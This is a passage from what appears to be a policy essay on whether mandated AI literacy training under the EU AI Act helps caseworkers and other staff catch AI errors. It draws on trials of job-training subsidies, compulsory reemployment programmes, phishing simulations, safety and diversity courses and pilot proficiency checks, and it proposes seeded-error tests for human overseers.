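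France had similar trouble with its personal training account, which gives most workers €500 a year to spend on courses. In late 2019 an app let people book courses directly, and fraudsters began calling and texting them to get at their balances. Tracfin, the French financial intelligence unit, reported about €43 million of suspected fraud in 2021, up from about €8 million the year before. Parliament banned unsolicited selling of these courses in December 2022, and since May 2024 most users have had to pay about €100 towards a course.

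Tighter controls do not guarantee good teaching. Train to Gain used contracted providers, and the National Audit Office found that success rates at the 100 largest ranged from 8 to 99 per cent. By January 2009, 18 per cent of providers had errors in more than 5 per cent of their funding claims, and 42 per cent lacked robust internal controls.

Learners can punish bad providers by going elsewhere, but only if they can tell that a course is bad, which is easier for a language course than for one on checking AI output. Someone who still cannot order a meal after ten Spanish lessons knows that something is wrong, whereas a caseworker who still misses errors does not know which ones she is missing and may well leave the course more confident. A government that pays for courses on checking AI output would therefore have to test what people can do at the end.

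### A British fund for AI training

The UK government tried to test an AI training subsidy with a randomised trial. In April 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) opened the £7.4 million Flexible AI Upskilling Fund, which paid half the cost of AI training for small and medium-sized firms in professional and business services, such as accountants and consultancies. Firms chose their own courses from accredited providers. DSIT expected 4,000 applications and planned to fund 2,000 firms.

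Only 553 firms applied, even after DSIT extended the deadline. It approved 327 applications, 181 firms claimed their money, and the fund paid out £381,096, about 5 per cent of its budget. DSIT's *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026), which the research company Ipsos carried out, explains that there were too few firms for a trial to detect an effect, so the department abandoned the lottery.

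Price does not seem to have been the main obstacle to demand, since only 41 per cent of the successful applicants that answered the evaluation's survey gave extra funding for training as a reason for applying. Some firms struggled to find a suitable course, and others thought the application was too much work for a small grant. The accreditation rule, meant to guarantee quality, excluded some newer courses.

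There are also signs of deadweight. Some firms that were awarded funding said they had planned to pay for the training anyway, and some that were turned down went on to pay for it themselves. Of the 105 employees who answered a survey, 64 per cent had already received other AI training in the past year. DSIT concluded that the fund had reached many firms that were already committed to training their staff.

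More firms wanted to learn to use AI than to check its output. When asked about the purpose of the training, 79 per cent of applicants chose solving problems with AI systems, and 36 per cent chose judging the accuracy and reliability of their output. Yet only 46 per cent of employees said they could quality-assure AI output, while 84 per cent said they understood the risks of AI.

These answers measure people's confidence in their own abilities, often before they had taken the funded course. The employees who answered may also have been keener than those who didn't. The evaluation so far has no comparison group and no test of skill, so it can't show whether the courses taught anyone to catch an error. DSIT plans to use administrative data to study the fund's effects on firms' performance, but with 181 firms it will be hard to detect any but a very large effect. A rise in productivity wouldn't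 show that staff had learned to catch errors either, because they may finish more work by checking less of it.

Other evidence on employers' AI training is weaker still. In UK government case studies, users in a pilot of about 2,000 employees at one organisation reported saving up to four hours a week. These self-reports don't show how many errors the users missed.

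## What happens when training is compulsory?

Subsidies leave people free to stay away, and the Swiss vouchers had the least effect on people with the least schooling. Compulsion makes everybody attend. Governments require unemployed people to attend programmes as a condition of their benefits, and they require employers to train their staff. Article 4 does the latter, but the trials with unemployed people show most clearly the effect of the obligation itself, before anyone has learned anything.

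### Leaving before the course begins

In October 1994 Kentucky began requiring some people on unemployment benefits to use job-search services. A statistical model predicted how much of the 26 weeks of benefits each claimant would use, and each local office called in those with the highest predictions until it ran out of places. When several people tied for the last places, a lottery decided who had to take part. By June 1996, 286 of these lotteries had selected 1,236 people and exempted 745.

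Black, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, found that people who had to take part in reemployment services spent about 2.2 fewer weeks on benefits and earned $1,054 more over the following year. The estimate of 2.2 weeks is probably too high, because they received only $143 less in benefits, which is less than one average weekly payment of $168.

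Claimants learned of the obligation from a letter, usually in the third or fourth week, which warned that they could lose their benefits if they ignored it. At about that point 13 per cent of them left the benefit rolls, compared with 4 per cent of the control group. That gap was about three quarters of the largest difference between the groups at any time. The extra earnings came almost entirely in the first six months, as one would expect if people had simply gone back to work sooner.

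Economists call this a threat effect. Black and colleagues describe the obligation as a "leisure tax", because it takes up the time of people who could find a job if they tried. Even a small obligation produced the effect, as most people who turned up for the first session went on to activities that took only four to six hours. One drawback was that people who had to take part were 6 percentage points more likely to leave benefits and then return. Some had probably taken the first job they could get.

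The same pattern appears outside Kentucky. In *The Threat Effect of Active Labor Market Programs*, Filges and Hansen (2017) reviewed studies of what unemployed people do before a programme starts and estimated a pooled hazard ratio of 1.25 for leaving unemployment. So if 8 in 100 unemployed people would normally leave unemployment in a given week, about 10 in 100 leave when they are due to start a programme.

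The content of a programme can still matter. *Do Reemployment Programs for the Unemployed Work for Youth?* (2020) compares four American programmes for young claimants during the Great Recession. Three of them mainly monitored people and referred them to services. These got people off benefits early but barely changed their employment or earnings. The fourth added compulsory counselling and clearly raised both.

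In *Long-Term and Heterogeneous Effects of Job-Search Assistance*, Manoli, Michaelides and Patel found that a similar programme in Nevada, from 2009, raised participants' employment and earnings over eight years. But they estimate that it reduced the long-term employment of roughly 40 per cent of the people in the study, some of whom moved on to disability benefits. A compulsory programme can therefore harm many participants even when its average effect is positive.

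The most recent large trial covered 23,549 claimants in Rhode Island in 2022 and 2023. Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum (2025) found in *Rhode Island Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment (RESEA) Program Evaluation* that two compulsory meetings with a job coach cut claimants' time on benefits by about two weeks and raised their annual wages by $1,153, or 3.5 per cent. The state saved about $7.9 million in benefits and spent $2.99 million. The trial could not show how much of the effect came from the coaching and how much from the prospect of having to attend.

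People tend to look for the easiest way out of an obligation. Unemployed claimants who are ready to work can avoid a compulsory programme by taking a job, which is what the government wants, so the programme can succeed even if its content is poor. Employees who have to take an AI course cannot get out of it by catching AI errors. The easiest option for them is to click through the slides, which helps nobody, so the success of a duty to train staff depends much more on what the course contains.

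### Teaching staff to spot fraudulent emails

Phishing emails imitate a colleague, a bank or an IT department to trick people into clicking on a link or giving away a password. Training people to spot them is the closest match to training people to oversee AI, because in both cases staff must notice a rare deception among mostly genuine material while they are busy with something else. Employers can also measure the result cheaply by sending out harmless imitations. These are seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real work to see whether people catch them.

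Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, the security team sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month, using ten different emails.

All employees had to take an annual online security course, with videos and quizzes mostly about phishing and similar tricks. People who had completed it in the past month were as likely to click on a fake email as people who had completed it more than a year earlier.

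This is weaker evidence against the annual course than it looks. Nobody randomly assigned completion dates, and almost everyone had taken the course at some point. If it had made people permanently more careful, those trained recently and those trained long ago would also have done equally well. Ho and colleagues think this unlikely, because earlier studies found that gains on security quizzes disappear within months. They are probably right, but their data cannot distinguish a course with no effect from one with a permanent effect.

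The lottery instead tested embedded training, in which anyone who clicks on a fake phishing email immediately sees a lesson. The hospital randomly divided staff into five groups of about 3,950. Four groups got different versions of the lesson, and the fifth, the control group, got an error page that did not mention phishing. After the first month, people in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group. The choice of email mattered far more, as fewer than 2 per cent of recipients fell for a request to reset a password, while about 31 per cent fell for a notice about vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56 per cent of staff had clicked at least once.

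Few people read the lessons. Depending on the version, 37 to 51 per cent of sessions ended as soon as the page opened, and people completed the lesson in only 24 per cent of sessions. People who completed an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who saw one without completing it. Those who completed it may have been more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because people who completed the plain text version did no better than those who didn't.

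*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a trial in which 14,733 employees of a large company in logistics, finance, transport and IT received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Half were randomly assigned to see a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half, and did something dangerous, such as typing in a password, 27 per cent more often.

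Lain and colleagues suggest that the page may have given people a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them. Nobody had to read the page, so the trial does not show what would have happened if people had studied it.

Other groups in the trial saw a short warning above the simulated emails that they looked suspicious. These groups clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 for an equally large group without warnings, a reduction of almost two thirds. Adding reasons for the suspicion made no significant difference. The trial overstates how well warnings would work in practice, because every simulated email carried one, whereas a real filter would miss some. Still, the warnings were far more effective than lessons given after a mistake.

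### Is it the lesson or the reminder?

In a follow-up trial, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*) sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. Some of the people who failed got a lesson, and others got only a notice about the consequences of failing again. The notice protected people at least as well as the lesson did. The researchers concluded that the training helped by reminding people that phishing exists, and that the main problem was inattention rather than lack of knowledge. Forcing the most susceptible employees to complete the training material did not significantly improve their results.

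If these findings are right, a single AI literacy course at the start of a job, even a good one, will do little. Regular reminders would be cheaper and might work better. But six weeks is short, and the trials counted clicks on fake emails, not the genuine messages that staff ignored, so staff may have become more suspicious without getting better at telling fake emails from real ones. In a benefits office, that kind of suspicion would lead staff to rely too little on AI.

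The most favourable evidence comes from programmes that repeat the exercise constantly. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a company with more than 1,300 employees that ran simulations with immediate feedback for a year. Susceptibility dropped by 52 per cent within six to eight months, and about 70 per cent of those who fell for one email never repeated the mistake. The researchers acknowledge that they could not fully rule out other explanations, and the drop is hard to interpret because some emails fool 15 times as many people as others.

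Training logs can also make a programme look worse than it is. At one American university, 20 per cent of staff who clicked on one simulated email also clicked on the next, compared with 9 per cent of those who had not. Staff who clicked were shown a training page, so the training might seem to have backfired. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 19,341 employees and 17 simulations to estimate how much of this gap came from the click and the training page themselves. The estimate is between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, because much of the gap comes from stable differences between people. The same selection bias arises when a manager responds to an employee's mistake by sending them on an AI course.

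The page's design also seemed to matter. Pages that appealed to emotion, offered a simple rule of thumb or pushed people to report suspicious emails largely removed the tendency to click again. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email slightly increased it. Hydari and colleagues did not assign these designs at random, so the finding is a better reason to run a trial than to adopt particular designs.

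Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) pooled 69 studies of cybersecurity training and found the same gap between knowledge and behaviour. The average effect on outcomes such as knowledge and attitudes was very large, at about 1.0σ. The effect on behaviour was 0.36σ, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

Small training effects may be worth more in AI oversight than in security. An attacker who emails 20,000 people needs only one to click, so cutting the click rate from 10 to 8 per cent hardly protects the organisation. Wrong benefit letters harm people one at a time, so each one a caseworker catches saves a claimant some money. But the caseworker must also know the benefit rules to spot a wrong letter, whereas the signs of a phishing email are much the same in every job.

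### Safety, diversity and harassment courses

Employers have had to provide safety training for much longer. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Training* (Robson et al., 2012) covered 22 randomised trials and found strong evidence that training changes how people work, but not enough evidence that it reduces injuries or illness. Serious injuries are rare, so a trial with a few hundred workers would miss even a worthwhile reduction. Still, employers have no proof that the course prevents accidents.

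The teaching method seems to make a large difference. *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)* describes how Burke and colleagues divided safety training into three levels in 2006. The least engaging level uses lectures, videos and pamphlets, the middle one uses feedback and interactive computer lessons, and the most engaging one has people practise the task themselves. The most engaging methods were about three times as effective as the least engaging, chiefly at teaching knowledge and skills, while the results for behaviour on the job were mixed.

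Lectures are still the most common form of safety training, according to *Tailoring Safety Training Material to Migrant Farmworkers*. *Virtual learning environment and its relationship with worker characteristics* reports that Loosemore and Malouf studied compulsory safety courses for construction workers and found that attitude scores rose by only 3.78 per cent. A course with hands-on practice costs more to run, and an employer who only wants to meet a requirement has little reason to pay for it.

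The best-known case against compulsion comes from diversity training. *Why Diversity Programs Fail* (2016), by the sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev, draws on three decades of data from more than 800 American firms. Five years after firms made diversity training compulsory for managers, the share of Black women among their managers had fallen by about 9 per cent on average, and the shares of white women, Black men and Hispanic people had not risen. Voluntary training was followed by gains for several groups. Dobbin and Kalev think people resent being told what to think and react against it.

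But firms choose whether to make training compulsory, and some do so after a lawsuit or a scandal. Such a firm might have lost Black women managers anyway. Any effect of training on this outcome would also be indirect, since the outcome depends on who applies, who gets promoted and who leaves. The evidence that compulsory diversity courses do little is fairly convincing, and much stronger than the evidence that they do harm.

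A later study by the same two sociologists, *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019), suggests that the content of training matters, rather than whether it is compulsory. It followed 805 firms over 32 years. Harassment training for all employees, which mostly lists forbidden behaviour, was followed by a fall in the number of women managers. Training for managers, which teaches them to look for signs of trouble and step in, was followed by a rise. The study has the same selection problem, but the manager training resembles training for oversight, while the all-employee training resembles a slide deck on AI risks.

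A course on AI errors probably causes less resentment than one on prejudice, because it does not suggest that participants have done something wrong. Boredom seems the more likely problem, as it was in the hospital, where most people closed the lesson within a minute.

### Why a duty to train produces records

Under an obligation of means, the employer has to show that it took measures, but not what staff can do afterwards. The easiest proof is a dated attendance list.

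The benefits office example from the discussion of subsidies shows how this affects the choice of course. A practical course costs €300 per caseworker and leads each one to catch ten more wrong letters, which saves the office €100 and claimants €1,000. Suppose the law now requires training, a slideshow costs €20 per caseworker, and an office that can't show any training can expect to pay €50 per caseworker in fines and legal claims.

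| Choice | Net cost to the office per caseworker | Claimants' losses avoided |
|---|---|---|
| No training | €50 | €0 |
| Slideshow | €20 | €0 |
| Practical course | €300 − €100 = €200 | €1,000 |

The office buys the slideshow. Raising the fine from €50 to €5,000 would not change that, because the slideshow already avoids the fine. If the office had to compensate claimants for its wrong letters, the ten letters would add €1,000 to the cost of either of the first two options, and the practical course would be by far the cheapest. The duty to train makes doing nothing more expensive, but the office has a financial reason to buy a better course only if it must also pay for its errors.

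Firms seem to respond to outside incentives to train staff. Ho and colleagues note that organisations deploy security training partly to satisfy regulators and insurers, and Lain and colleagues cite research finding that organisations mostly want simple metrics from it. American harassment law is another example. In 1998 the Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment. Training sessions became part of that defence, whether or not they reduced harassment.

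Governments that impose a duty on individuals face the same problem. Until late November 2021, unemployed people selected for Rhode Island's programme had to schedule a meeting with a job coach but did not have to attend it. The state then made attendance compulsory, and during the later trial it checked every Monday who had failed to comply and stopped their benefits by Wednesday. Recording attendance was an improvement on recording appointments, but attendance is still only the first step from a course to its outcome.

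Legislators have reasonable grounds for requiring employers to provide training rather than guarantee its results. An employer cannot make an employee learn, and a small firm may be unable to measure what its staff can do. A firm that must guarantee results may hide errors or set an easy test. Compulsion also reaches people who would never have chosen a course, including the less educated workers whom vouchers miss. A training record does not fully protect an employer either, because a court could still find that the employer had neglected its duty of care if it knew that its course did not work. These reasons justify a basic duty to train, but they do not justify treating a training record as evidence of competence.

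Workplace inspections suggest an alternative to compulsory training. In California, safety inspectors chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared them with similar workplaces that were not inspected. The injury rate fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces. Inspectors looked for hazards on the shop floor and could fine firms for them. Counting how many people had taken a safety course would have been easier, but it would have given firms less reason to fix hazards.

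### Pilots, who have to pass

Airline pilots also have to train, and few people think their training is a formality. Under European rules, a pilot normally takes a proficiency check every six months, usually in a simulator, where an examiner introduces problems such as an engine failure during take-off. The pilot must also renew the right to fly a given type of aircraft every year. A pilot who fails cannot fly passengers again until they pass.

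| | Annual security course at UC San Diego Health | Airline pilots in Europe | Training under Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must do | Complete videos and quizzes | Handle emergencies safely in a simulator | Nothing that the law specifies |
| How often | Once a year | Usually every six months | No set interval |
| Who decides whether they are competent | Nobody | A qualified examiner | The employer, if it wishes |
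| What happens if they are not | Nothing, as staff knew that test results would not affect their jobs | They stop flying until they pass | Nothing under the Act |

The last row probably matters most. A pilot who fails the check cannot work, so the pilot has a reason to prepare and the airline has a reason to teach well. Pilots cannot pass by clicking through the material. The kind of threat that moved claimants in Kentucky off benefits makes pilots practise, because practising is the easiest way to pass.

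Airlines also have their own reasons to accept the cost of simulator training. A simulator costs millions, and every session takes the crew off the schedule, but a single crash can kill hundreds of people and ruin the company. Pilots have a personal stake because they are on the aircraft, whereas a caseworker who misses an error in a letter loses nothing and may never hear of it.

Nobody has run a trial in which some pilots skip their checks, so the direct evidence that the checks work is weaker than their reputation suggests. Flying has become safer, but for many reasons, including better engines, weather radar and collision warnings, so it is hard to tell how much the checks contributed. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots responded well to emergencies presented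 as they had been in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came as a surprise. Even a demanding check can therefore teach people to pass it without preparing them well for unexpected situations.

### Could overseers of AI face similar checks?

Testing people who oversee AI systems would be easier than testing pilots in one respect, because most of the work takes place on a screen. An office can test a caseworker without a simulator by giving her a set of old letters, some with planted errors, and recording which errors she catches and how many correct letters she rejects. Overseers could qualify for one AI system, as pilots qualify for one type of aircraft. But they would have to requalify after any major update, and suppliers update AI systems far more often than manufacturers redesign aircraft.

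Some jobs would be hard to test. An examiner knows what a pilot should do when an engine fails and can check an income limit against the benefit rules, but there is often no agreed answer to which of two job applicants a recruiter should prefer. A test for recruiters could include only clear errors, such as a ranking that ignores a required qualification, so it would miss subtler ones.

A reliable test also takes a long time. Suppose an office wants to distinguish a caseworker who catches 80 per cent of wrong letters from one who catches 60 per cent. If the test includes ten wrong letters and the pass mark is seven, the better caseworker will fail 12 per cent of the time by chance, and the weaker one will pass 38 per cent of the time. With 50 wrong letters and a pass mark of 35, those figures fall to about 3 and 10 per cent. But if one letter in ten is wrong, the test needs 500 letters, which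 would take nearly 17 hours at two minutes each.

Offices could avoid that by spreading the test over ordinary work. Airports already do this with luggage screeners. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A benefits office could plant about one error a week in a caseworker's work, tell her immediately whether she caught it, and have about 50 results for her by the end of the year. It would have to make sure that no planted error reached a claimant. This would combine the regular reminders that seem to help against phishing with the surprise that was missing from the pilots' training.

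Testing everyone who uses a chatbot at work on seeded errors would make little sense. The case is much stronger for people who oversee high-risk systems, since Article 26(2) will require deployers to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence. National authorities or standards bodies could define that competence as passing a seeded-error test, and require people who fail the test to hand over the oversight until they pass. They have until December 2027, when the first of these rules take effect.

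They would also have to decide who chooses the seeded errors. Aviation regulators specify what a pilot must handle, and an airline cannot replace the engine failure test with something easier. A deployer that chose its own seeded errors could pick ones that nobody would miss, and its records would show a perfect score.

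## How far does evidence on jobs and earnings carry over to overseeing AI?

Most trials of publicly funded training measured whether people found work and how much they earned. A caseworker who checks AI-drafted letters already has a job, and the question is whether a course helps her catch more mistakes. Governments often have to judge whether results from one setting will hold in another, and researchers have developed some methods for this.

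### Asking why a programme worked

Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster of J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, describe a Kenyan trial in *The Generalizability Puzzle*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review. Eighth-grade pupils watched a ten-minute video and saw figures showing that HIV was more common among older men. Over the following year, the number of teenage girls who became pregnant by an older man fell by more than 60 per cent. In 2013 the Rwandan government wanted to know whether the programme would also work in Rwanda.

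The programme had probably worked in Kenya because girls there did not know that older men were riskier partners. A two-week survey showed that most Rwandan girls already knew this. Rwandan students also greatly overestimated the general risk, and about 42 per cent thought that more than a fifth of men in their twenties had HIV, when the true rate was below 2 per cent. Accurate figures might have made girls less careful, so J-PAL advised against the programme in Rwanda.

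An AI course could fail in the same way. Employees surveyed for Britain's AI training fund were far more likely to say they understood AI's risks than to say they could check the quality of its output. If that is typical, a course teaching that AI makes mistakes will mostly tell people what they already know. It could even do harm, since caseworkers who think one letter in five is wrong may check less carefully after learning that the true figure is one in ten. Employers could use a short questionnaire before the course to find out what their staff believe.

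Bates and Glennerster recommend checking whether the mechanism behind a result (the reason people responded as they did) also applies in the new setting, rather than whether the two places are similar. Job training can work through several mechanisms, and few of them apply to overseeing AI.

| What helped people find work or earn more | Example | Counterpart in catching AI errors |
|---|---|---|
| New skills | IT training at Per Scholas | Learning how a system fails and how to check it |
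| A certificate that employers recognise | Vocational training in Uganda | None |
| A move to a better-paid industry | WorkAdvance | None |
| Personal help from staff | Mathematica's trial of job centres | Perhaps a colleague to ask about a doubtful letter |
| Pressure to look for work | The letters to claimants in Kentucky | None |

The job-training record is too optimistic a guide to training people to oversee AI, because attending a course can raise a trainee's earnings even if they learn little, but it cannot by itself help a caseworker catch more errors. Nobody knows how much too optimistic it is, because the trials tested whole programmes rather than their separate parts. Bates and Glennerster likewise admit that there is little evidence on exactly why the Kenyan video worked.

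### Earnings and errors

In another respect, the record understates what training can do. Earnings depend on much more than what someone learned, so a course that does not raise them may still have taught people something. Job Corps gave many more young people a vocational certificate, yet barely changed their long-run earnings. A trained welder may not find a welding job, but a caseworker who learns to spot a wrong income limit can use that skill at work the next day.

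Learning to oversee AI also benefits the trainee less than job training does. Someone who retrains as a nurse expects to earn more, which gives her a reason to study for two years, but when a caseworker checks an AI's output, most of the benefit goes to claimants. Screening also probably left the best sectoral programmes with motivated applicants. Employees on a compulsory course will probably make less effort, and so learn less than the job-training results suggest.

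Evidence on jobs and earnings may understate the value of what trainees learn about overseeing AI. If an AI system uses last year's income limit in every letter, one caseworker who reports the fault can protect all the claimants. Suppose ten caseworkers see such letters and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing and reporting the fault. The chance that at least one reports it is 65 per cent. If a course raises each person's chance to 15 per cent, the chance of at least one report rises to 80 per cent. The gain is smaller if everyone learns to look in the same places and so misses the same faults.

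The labour market also helps people keep up a skill. Employers pay a good network technician more, and she can tell when a repair has worked. A caseworker overseeing an AI system rarely hears of the errors she misses, and she is neither rewarded for checking well nor warned when she stops. Oversight skills are therefore likely to fade sooner than the lasting gains from programmes such as Project QUEST suggest.

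Vaccination resembles checking AI output because both take effort now to prevent a harm that may never appear. In a trial in rural India that Glennerster helped to evaluate, some villages had regular mobile vaccination camps, and others had camps that also gave parents a kilogram of lentils at each visit and a set of metal plates at the end. Full immunisation reached 39 per cent around the camps with incentives, compared with 6 per cent in the control communities. Most parents accepted vaccines even without incentives, as 78 per cent of children got at least one dose, but most did not finish the course. Small incentives and added convenience made a large difference. If checking AI output works similarly, a link from each letter to the relevant rule might improve checking more than another hour of teaching. That is a guess, but an employer could easily test it.

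### People in work and short courses

Long courses for unemployed people show little benefit at first because participants search less for work while they train (the lock-in effect). Employees on a two-hour AI course lose only two hours of work. They also already know their job, so the course needs to teach them less. For both reasons, evaluations of job training are too pessimistic a guide to short AI courses for employees.

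People with jobs may have less to gain from training. Training helped the long-term unemployed most, and the Swiss and Dutch voucher experiments, which included many people with jobs, found no significant effect on pay. Those experiments mostly paid for general courses and did not test skills, so they provide little evidence about a course designed around one AI system.

The difference in length is a clearer reason for pessimism. Job Corps gave participants about 3,000 times as much extra teaching as a twenty-minute online lesson would. The Kenyan video is evidence that a very short lesson can have a large effect when it supplies one missing fact that matters for a decision people are already making, such as "This system does not know about the rule change in April". But finding unfamiliar errors among hundreds of letters is a skill, which people usually need practice to acquire.

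A short course is also cheap, so it doesn't need to achieve much to be worth the money. Suppose an online lesson costs €20 per caseworker, and each extra wrong letter a caseworker catches saves the office and the claimant €110 together. The lesson pays for itself if it leads to one extra catch for every five or six caseworkers. If each caseworker handles 2,000 letters a year, 200 of them wrong, the share of errors they catch has to rise by only about 0.1 percentage points.

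This argument for cheap courses is correct but incomplete, and nobody could check whether a particular course meets the target. If caseworkers' catch rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, a trial would need more than 150,000 caseworkers in each group to reliably detect an effect this small. Side effects could also cancel out the benefit. If the lesson made each caseworker hold back an extra 1 per cent of her 1,800 correct letters, at a cost of €3 each in wasted time, that would add €54 to the €20 price. The lesson would then have to prevent nearly four times as many errors to be worthwhile.

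### What carries over whatever the outcome

The findings about selection bias and deadweight in job training would hold even if the evaluators had measured errors instead of earnings. Deadweight could be large among employees who use AI every day and discover its weaknesses for themselves.

The four WorkAdvance providers got very different results even though they all used the same model. Article 4 lets each employer design its own measures, so the quality of AI courses will probably vary at least as much.

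Training for a specific job also matters in both settings, but for different reasons. In the sectoral programmes it led to better-paid work, while a caseworker needs it to know the rules she is checking the AI's output against.

People also learn more from teaching that matches what they already know. In Kenya, new textbooks helped only the pupils at the top of the class, but all groups improved when schools grouped children by their starting level. In India, tutoring in basic skills helped children who had fallen behind. Researchers in Chicago drew on these results and on tutoring in Texas to design a two-on-one programme that greatly improved the maths scores of struggling high school boys. These results are a good reason to expect little from a single AI course for a whole workforce. Article 4 tells employers to take account of what their staff know, but they can save money by giving everyone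 the same slides.

### How much results vary from one study to the next

Matching programmes by mechanism cannot make predictions precise. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) covers 635 studies of 20 kinds of international development programme and finds that results for the same kind of programme differ greatly. Collins gives its main figures in *Generalisability*, a chapter on trial design. Using one study to predict whether a similar one would find a positive or negative effect gave the right answer 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Predictions of the effect's size were typically wrong by about 249 per cent, so if a programme's average effect were 2 points, a typical error would be about 5 points.

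In a 2019 presentation of the same research, Vivalt put the first figure at 67 per cent and estimated that chance explained only 9 per cent of the variation, so most of it reflects real differences between programmes, places and people. Predictions were right at least 90 per cent of the time for only a few combinations of programme and outcome, such as bed nets and malaria, or text-message reminders and attendance. For financial literacy training, they were barely better than a coin toss on most outcomes. That is discouraging, because financial literacy training is the closest programme on Vivalt's list to AI literacy courses. Both teach general knowledge in the hope that people will later make better decisions.

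Vivalt's figures are for predicting one study's result from another's when both measure the same outcome. It is harder to use a programme's effect on earnings to predict how many AI errors trainees will catch. The average of Card and colleagues' 207 studies is a better starting point than any single trial, but it doesn't narrow the range of results the next programme might have.

Programmes run by governments also had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after Vivalt allowed for study size. In the 2019 figures, the gap was about 0.06 standard deviations, or half the average effect of employment programmes one to two years after they end.

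### Why effects shrink at scale

The most useful evidence on how much effects shrink comes from nudges, light-touch measures such as reminders and simpler letters. Nudges are closer to a twenty-minute lesson than job training is. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared 26 trials from academic journals with 126 trials from the complete records of two units that test nudges for American governments. The published nudges raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by 8.7 percentage points on average. The government nudges, which reached over 23 million people, raised it by 1.4 points, about a sixth as much.

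Most of this gap probably arose because researchers mainly published trials with significant results, not because nudges stopped working when governments adopted them. The typical group in a published trial had 484 people, which is enough to detect an effect of 6.3 points reliably. In a trial that small, an estimate has to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. A nudge whose true effect is 1.4 points can reach that only if chance makes the effect look about three times as large. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers published only about one in ten trials without a significant result, so most published estimates are ones that chance inflated.

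In the 2022 version of their paper, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap in effects between academic and government nudge trials to selective publication, and most of the rest to differences in the kind of nudge. The academic trials used more face-to-face contact, while government units mostly sent letters and emails. An employer that replaces a workshop from a published trial with an emailed module is similarly moving from face-to-face contact to email.

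The median forecaster in the study expected the government nudges to add 4 points, but they added 1.4. People who worked on nudges for a living came much closer, expecting 1.95. Officials who know AI training only from published trials may well be too optimistic in the same way. The 1.4 points were still worth having, since sending one more letter costs almost nothing.

The results from sectoral training programmes need a larger discount than Card and colleagues' averages, which come largely from programmes that governments were already running and so include much of the loss from ordinary delivery. Year Up, Project QUEST and Per Scholas are specialised organisations with their own staff and methods. Innovations for Poverty Action (2025), a research organisation, warns that a pilot with highly trained and closely supervised staff may produce weaker results when delivered through existing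 public systems. The sectoral results therefore show what very good training can do, and we should expect an ordinary employer's AI course to do considerably less.

### Is catching errors the wrong test?

Defenders of literacy laws could object that this comparison sets the wrong standard, because the law is meant to give everyone a modest grounding and separate rules deal with those who oversee high-risk systems. The European Commission's 2025 questions and answers on Article 4 partly support this reading. They say that employees who use ChatGPT to write advertisements should know about specific risks such as hallucination (the invention of false information), and that employers have no duty to measure what staff know.

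The objection is right about some people. A marketing assistant who uses a chatbot to suggest slogans needs little more than awareness. Members of the public need different knowledge. If an AI system helped to reject someone's benefit claim, she needs to know that she can challenge the decision. A course that taught her this would have succeeded even if she never learned to check the system's output.

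But awareness alone does not achieve what the legislators wanted from literacy. The relevant part of the Act's preamble, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Recital 20* and left unchanged by the 2026 amendments, aims to obtain the greatest benefits from AI while protecting fundamental rights, health and safety, and to enable democratic control. It lists "the suitable ways in which to interpret the AI system's output" among the things people may need to understand. The preamble to the amending law, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, also says that the changes should not reduce the level of protection. A recital does not bind employers, but it is the best available evidence of what the duty is for.

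In its answers, the Commission also says that Article 4 reinforces the Act's provisions on human oversight, and that people who review AI output need skills suited to the system they use. These answers predate the amendment, which changed how much employers must do but not the definition of literacy. Velasco and colleagues, writing after the amendment, similarly propose a framework in which ordinary employees who have to use AI in their jobs should learn to interpret and verify its output.

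Awareness protects a claimant only if somebody acts on it. A caseworker may know that AI invents rules and still approve a letter that cites an invented one. She has met the definition's minimum, but the claimant loses as much money as if the caseworker had never taken the course. Catching errors is therefore a fair test of the law's purpose for staff who approve output that affects other people, even though Article 4 does not require them to pass it.

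## Does AI training make people better at catching AI errors?

Researchers have directly tested whether AI training makes people better at catching AI errors in a few experiments, mostly since 2021. Training helped when people practised on the kind of mistake they later had to find. General information about how AI works and fails helped less, and in one trial it made people reject more correct output. Many of the trials had fewer than 120 participants, and several had no untrained comparison group.

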